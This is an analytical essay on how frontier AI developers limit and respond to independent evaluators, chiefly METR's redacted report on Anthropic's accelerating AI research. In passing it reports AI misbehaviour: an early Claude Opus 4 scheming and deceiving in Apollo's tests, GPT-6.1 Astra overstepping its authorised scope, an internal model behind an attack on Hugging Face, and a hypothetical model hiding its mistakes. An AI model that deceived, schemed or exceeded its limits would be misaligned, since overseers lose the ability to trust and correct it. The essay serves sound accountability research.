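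The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996, and the FDA put pressure on the company, which dropped its objections. JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year. If that is right, the 27-month delay in publication cost up to $800 million.

Dong's finding became public because people outside the contract knew about it. JAMA's editors had read the manuscript, a reporter could ask why it had disappeared, and the company had to answer to a regulator. The drugs were also on sale, so another team could have repeated the study. An evaluator who finds a fault in an unreleased AI model usually lacks these outside checks.

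### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies also discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators at work so that trade secrets wouldn't leak, according to one person familiar with the talks. An observer might well prevent a leak, but an employee would be much less likely to tell an evaluator that the official figures are wrong if the observer also sat in on interviews.

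The consent clause in the contract that Reuters saw in effect gives the developer a right to approve the publication of non-public facts. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in their contracts. The public loses nothing when a firm hired to fix a developer's payroll keeps quiet about what it saw. But an evaluator's work is meant to inform the public, and almost everything the evaluator sees is confidential.

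The companies' replies to Reuters left much of this control in place. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other, which gave it a veto over those reports. OpenAI redacts confidential information, so it kept control over which facts appear in reports.

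Under OpenAI's November agreements, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. A rule like that would have barred evaluators from publishing results about the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which was an internal one.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company won't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its answer is to show evaluators much more than it shows the public and have them report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

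Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication rights | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Narrowly scoped investigations | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Two | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them in public | Nobody named |
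| Three | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to tier two | METR |

Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator but has not said which tier Faculty will join. If Faculty starts in tier one, Anthropic will be able to veto its reports, even though Amodei had promised embedded evaluators editorial freedom.

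Anthropic's veto can influence SecureBio's review even if Anthropic never uses it. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to write a review that Anthropic will like. A veto also seems stronger than Anthropic needs. If the worry is that a new reviewer will accidentally reveal a secret, Anthropic could comment on the draft and redact the secret.

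METR's terms are much better. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact.

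These categories are reasonable, though a company could stretch them. Legal privilege, for example, protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company could send every unfavorable study through its lawyers and then try to claim privilege, which an evaluator would find hard to dispute without seeing the studies.

#### METR's own terms

METR had published its own terms the day before. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access. METR wants to be able to say whether a developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

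Prompt publication matters because a developer that can delay a report for six months may not need to censor it. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the finding will seem out of date.

These terms require developers to disclose very little evidence. A developer could remove nine-tenths of a report and still comply, as long as METR could tell readers that material had been removed. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is stricter, but it also lets developers ask for redactions to protect intellectual property, a category that could cover much of what evaluators see inside a developer.

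### What developers removed from METR's reports

METR's 2026 publications are the best available record of how developers use these rights. On 20 October METR published a review that Anthropic had the power to veto, presumably because the work began before the new arrangement. METR released two more publications on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks part of what Anthropic had published in August, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

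| Publication | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Each of four companies could withhold its own non-public information | Removed nothing else that mattered, except where METR noted it |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Removed some, and gave feedback that led to changes in structure and tone |
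| Review of 20 October | Anthropic could veto it | Removed nothing |
| Review of the August risk report (5 November) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Acceleration report (5 November) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic didn't use its strongest right, which it held over the review of 20 October, but it used a weaker one to remove most of the key evidence from the acceleration report. The subject probably explains this difference more than the contract does, because details of how Anthropic builds models are very valuable to its rivals.

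The table can't show that vetoes are harmless, because it leaves out any review that Anthropic vetoed before publication. METR may also have written the October review more carefully because it knew about the veto. Outsiders would have to compare drafts to find out.

A developer can also keep evidence from readers without redacting any text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the risk report that Anthropic published in February. The report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

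### The report on faster AI research

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive with little warning. METR therefore set out to measure how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. That is roughly 140 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic gave METR free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

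*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages describing METR's access to information at Anthropic. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. It held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. METR believes the two employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

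In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR also neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

#### The estimate

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Some of the team disagreed.

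The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in the past 12 months as it would have made in about 23 months at its earlier pace.

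The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, or 13 to 35 months of earlier progress, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's early progress looks slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later change, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR based its headline figure on more than benchmarks, so the 1.4 doesn't refute it. But Anthropic removed much of this other evidence, so readers can't judge how well it makes up for the weakness of the benchmarks.

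METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would progress at twice the old rate with AI's contribution and at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR stresses that this guess is very uncertain. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus.

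Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

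#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The public version came out a week after the work ended, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its rights to delay it for long.

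METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, although METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. The simpler table below lists METR's main public answers alongside some of what readers are missing.

| Question | What METR could publish | What readers lack |
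|---|---|---|
| How much faster are models improving? | About twice as fast, plus the AECI estimates | More detailed estimates, which the redactions limited |
| What is causing it? | Mostly AI, with about 80% as a rough guess | The details of what is driving the speed-up |
| Will anything slow it down soon? | No sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
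| What did METR see? | A summary of the data | The detailed description |

The row on bottlenecks is probably the most serious for anyone planning ahead. A bottleneck is a constraint, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its present view. An outside expert might notice something METR overlooked, but she would need to see the analysis.

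METR also admits that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it all together. This makes the redactions more harmful. If the evidence were clear, one competent team could read it for everyone. When it is ambiguous, more readers are useful because they will disagree, and their disagreement shows how far the conclusion can be trusted. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

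#### What a reader can still check

Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models on public benchmarks and plot the scores over time, but that won't settle much, because the acceleration is much less clear in those models alone. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

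Outsiders may be able to check some of this later. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, and METR refers to them by codenames. If Anthropic releases one of them and says which codename it had, outsiders can run the same benchmarks and compare their scores with those in METR's report. A large gap would cast doubt on Anthropic's records. If Anthropic never releases these models, outsiders won't be able to repeat the measurements.

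Readers can also check whether METR's conclusions follow from what it did publish. METR helps by listing reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It may have underestimated the acceleration if growth has sped up again very recently, or overestimated it if AECI, which concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, makes overall progress look better than it is.

### Two versions of the August risk report

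METR's companion review caught a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which no member of the public could have found. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added in private that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible.

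METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". More generally, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. (It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, though it thought they might have crossed an early warning threshold.)

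This is a small example of selective reporting. Anthropic's sentence can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and the company had reason to think its estimate was on the high side. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a figure of 1.3 or 1.5.

The correction is a strong argument for outside evaluation. METR could make it only because METR had read both versions, and Anthropic let METR publish the criticism even though Anthropic could have redacted the non-public figures. The public did not learn of the difference until November, but would probably never have learned of it without METR.

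### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the reports appeared. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic did not disclose exactly what is driving the speed-up because the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

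The roadmap argument deserves to be taken seriously because METR is concerned that AI research may accelerate faster than people can make it safe. If the full report describes which uses of AI saved Anthropic the most time, publishing it could help every competitor do the same. Someone who wants the industry to slow down therefore has reason to be wary of publishing those details.

Anthropic also published conclusions that are awkward for it. METR reported that the company had roughly doubled its pace, less than two months after its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. A company that wanted to hide the acceleration would have cut that finding first. But some people at Anthropic may have welcomed it. KSL reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast. Publishing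 this finding is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's openness than publishing a plainly damaging one would be.

The trouble with the defence is that it gives Anthropic a public-spirited reason to keep exactly what it would want to keep for commercial reasons. Even McCandlish might not be able to say which reason decided a particular cut, and an outsider can't tell because the published report looks the same either way.

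His argument is also stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of a training technique could clearly help a rival. A more precise estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing would help much less, because it doesn't reveal how Anthropic makes that progress. The analysis of bottlenecks falls in between. Rivals might use it to decide where to invest, but governments also need it to judge how much time they have. McCandlish's post doesn't explain the redactions category by category, so readers can't tell whether they were sensible.

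Readers at least know about the redactions and can question them. METR explained in its notice that the conclusions depended on evidence readers couldn't see, and gave Anthropic's reason for withholding it. Within a day, an Anthropic co-founder publicly acknowledged that the redactions had a downside, said the company was still weighing them, and promised that it would publish its own analysis of its pace. That analysis will be useful, but Dong's case is a reason for caution when a company publishes its own account while withholding an outsider's evidence.

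The November report does not show how well the October terms work. McCandlish says the project began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them. It gave Anthropic the right to redact anything non-public, whereas redactions under tier three are supposed to be narrow. But Anthropic's 15 October announcement named compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and much of the evidence METR examined for the November report was of that kind. We will know how narrow the redactions are when we see whether METR could publish such evidence under the new terms.

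The roadmap argument doesn't require METR to be the only outside reader, because others could see the details without revealing them to competitors. thezvi, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic could also show the full 100 pages to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms and let it publish only whether it agrees with METR.

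Anthropic could also put an expiry date on its redactions. A technique that gives it an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, leaving little reason to hide METR's evidence about it.

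## Whether developers act on findings they did not want

Even if Anthropic had let METR publish all 100 pages of its acceleration report, the company could have carried on as before. Publication lets other people respond to a finding, but it doesn't oblige the developer to act.

Suppose an evaluator publishes a finding that a new model hides its mistakes in 5% of tasks. The developer can respond in four ways, and each is easy to misread.

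| Outcome | What the developer does | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | Delays the release, retrains the model or adds a safeguard | The developer may have planned this anyway |
| Document corrected | Adds the 5% figure to the system card and releases the model on the planned day | The correction may look like a repair |
| Disagreement stated | Explains why it thinks the figure is too high or the mistakes don't matter | Readers may take it for an excuse when the developer is right |
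| No response | Releases the model and doesn't comment | The developer may be fixing the fault privately |

A developer directly protects the people who use its model only by changing its decision. A corrected system card can still help a customer decide not to buy the model, and a stated disagreement gives other experts some reasons to check.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When deception would help the model reach a goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version internally or externally. Anthropic reported this advice in the system card it published with the finished model that May.

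Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 than the one Apollo had tested, so the release alone does not show that it ignored Apollo. According to the system card, the early version was far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and Anthropic had largely fixed this. In its own tests of later versions, Anthropic found that the model still took a lot of initiative but was less willing to deceive. It judged the finished model somewhat more prone to strategic deception than its predecessors, but not significantly more dangerous.

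The decision therefore changed in a sense, but it is hard to say how much Apollo influenced it. Developers routinely replace early versions, and Anthropic's own testers had found the same problem with obedience. Apollo's advice may have made the repair more urgent, or Anthropic may have made it anyway.

The system card relied on Anthropic's own tests to show that the fix had worked. A second test by Apollo would have been much better evidence, because Apollo could have checked the finished model for the behavior it had found worrying.

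### The survey of 16 employees

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows in more detail what a developer changes after criticism. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including AI research.

Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be very useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with the survey.

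The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. The question also appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged staff to underrate the model.

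Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with these five could bias the result even without pressure. If one in five people had misread the question, about two of the other 11 would have misread it too, and nobody followed up with them.

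METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

#### What changed between the two versions

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both in May and recommended reading the original.

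The original version includes a significant objection to how Anthropic presented the survey. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, which was inaccurate because one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The updated version drops this objection and a minor one because METR expected Anthropic to revise its text.

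METR's significant objections to the reasoning all remained, including those about the answer options and the heavy reliance on a survey, and its verdict on the report did not change. The expected correction would describe the survey more accurately, but the survey would still be weak.

Anthropic may have taken some of METR's other advice later. METR had objected that AI could dangerously speed up research long before it could do all the research alone, and had suggested tracking measures such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. By August Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its research, and it gave METR data on algorithmic efficiency for the autumn assessment, according to thezvi. Anthropic could have planned both steps anyway, but they suggest that judging a developer's response only by its next revision may be too harsh.

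#### A review that came after the release

METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the review came too late to affect the decision to release it.

The timing also made it easier for METR to agree with Anthropic. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release, so an evaluator with the same February report and a vote on whether to launch might have had to vote no.

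### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

In August Anthropic said that its models had not yet reached an early-warning threshold it had set for the automation of AI research. METR wrote in its companion review of 5 November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed that threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July, sets two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than more computing power or other resources.

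In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks it already has. She had not worked on the acceleration report or seen the unredacted version.

Two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because a small change in the baseline could decide it. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace of progress to its pace before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10% in that earlier period, the recent pace would be about 2.1 times the pace without AI's help, which is above the threshold. If instead the fastest sustained pace before AI's help was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would be about 1.7, which is below it.

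Anthropic's reply to METR was cooperative but incomplete. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report "in the coming weeks", according to his post in ETV Bharat. The report was also to cover how Anthropic measured up to its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, so it is not yet clear whether Anthropic will accept METR's view of the threshold, dispute it or leave the question open.

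#### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's reports, but Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay.

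The dates make METR's influence harder to judge. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its share-sale filing of 26 October, a delay of more than a month. METR published its reports ten days later, so their publication can't have caused the original decision to delay. METR's work might still have caused it, because its staff had studied Anthropic's data for more than ten weeks before the filing, and the company may have known roughly what they would conclude.

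Outsiders also can't verify the delay, as Tech Trenches complains, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. An embedded evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had waited if it had seen the November plan and could see when training began, and it wouldn't have to publish anything about how the model works.

### Why a finding needs a promise made beforehand

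Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that hides its mistakes in more than 2% of tasks. If an evaluator then reports 5%, the developer has to delay the release, dispute the figure or openly break its promise. Without the promise, managers can decide that 5% is tolerable, and they will make that decision just before a launch, when a delay would cost a lot of money. Agreeing on 2% would have been much easier a year earlier, when nobody knew whose product the limit would delay.

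The developer also has to promise a specific response. If it promises only to take any figure above 2% seriously, it can keep that promise by just discussing the result. An evaluator can show that the developer has crossed a threshold, but that finding rarely obliges the developer to do anything it hadn't already committed to.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

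This change makes an evaluator's finding less powerful. Under the old pledge, an evaluator who showed that a model was dangerous and its safeguards inadequate had made the case for a pause. Under the new policy, someone also has to decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead. An evaluator who works only inside Anthropic can't easily judge that, because it depends largely on unreleased models at other companies.

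According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic still intends to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold on AI research. Those safeguards would be useful, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the February policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. He thinks the parts that matter most are the regular risk reports, a published roadmap for safety work, and points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto a big advance in capabilities.

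Anthropic has already changed its threshold for automating AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the update. thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions are more detailed than the old ones. Detail helps evaluators, who can check a number more easily than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration". But a developer that can redefine a threshold between reports could also do so to avoid crossing it. There is no clear sign that Anthropic did this, and the new definition did not stop METR from concluding that the company might already have crossed the threshold.

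#### The case for flexibility

According to ABC News, Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If Anthropic promised to pause even when its competitors did not, a less careful company could also take the lead. An evaluator's accurate finding about Anthropic's model could then make the world more dangerous, because Anthropic would have to stop while others continued.

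Critics doubt that flexibility will lead to restraint. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the February policy among the Anthropic actions that troubled him, because it abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the model Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the actions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost to the company.

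A developer can hold back a model without a binding pledge to do so. But without one, an outsider who reports a danger cannot know whether the developer will hold the model back. That will depend on who is in charge, how close the competition is and how much a delay would cost at the time.

Amodei now wants legislators to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Anthropic's old pledge, but it would also apply to competitors, which would remove the main objection to pausing alone. However, Anthropic has given up its pledge before there is a law that could replace it.

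### The release OpenAI stopped

Developers sometimes act on unwelcome findings from their own staff. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. None of the outside findings above led as clearly to such a large decision.

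This is a good reason not to assume that developers always suppress unwelcome findings, but it is weaker evidence that outside evaluators are unnecessary. Developers run far more tests than outsiders do, and run them earlier, so most changed decisions will follow internal tests even if managers take both kinds equally seriously. If a developer gets 90 unwelcome findings from its own staff and 10 from outsiders, and acts on half of each, it will act on 45 internal findings and 5 outside ones.

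OpenAI's leaders also had unusually strong reasons to listen so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Releasing a model known to overstep its limits would have been very hard to defend if anything had gone wrong. METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack may have made managers more willing to believe their own testers, but they might have stopped the release even without the investigation.

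An outside evaluator could still have been useful after the decision. OpenAI may release a successor and say it has fixed the problem. If the same people fix the model, choose the new test and announce the result, the public can't tell whether the model improved or the test got easier. An evaluator who had seen the original failures could repeat the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Findings that never enter the record

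The published cases probably make developers look more responsive than they are. Suppose a developer receives 100 unwelcome findings and acts on 40 of them. It has little reason to hide those 40, because it can announce the repair along with the fault, so 36 become public. It hides most of the other 60, and only 12 become public. The developer has then acted on 75% of the published findings (36 of 48) but only 40% of all the findings it received.

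Anthropic could have created this kind of gap by vetoing METR's May review, but it didn't. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. This makes the May case more informative than one the public heard about only after it was over.

The published reviews also haven't tested Anthropic very hard. METR's reviews of the February reports on automated research and on sabotage, like its November review, questioned parts of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. thezvi's summary of METR's position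 is that it questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

Anthropic could therefore accept all of these conclusions without delaying a product. A developer can much more easily tolerate a reviewer who says its conclusion is right but its survey is bad than one who says its model is too dangerous to release. The closest case to a reviewer saying the latter is still Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, which concerned an early version that Anthropic had reason to change anyway.

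Developers also fix some faults before anyone publishes them, as Anthropic did during METR's 2025 sabotage review, so a reader who counts only the remaining criticisms will underestimate how much the developer has done.

Evaluators could measure both biases without revealing many secrets. Once a year, METR could publish how many recommendations it had made to each developer, including private ones, and how many the developer had followed, rejected with reasons or left unanswered. It could count faults too sensitive to describe without giving any details. A developer that had followed only three of its 40 private recommendations would then be expected to explain why, even if every published case about it had ended well.
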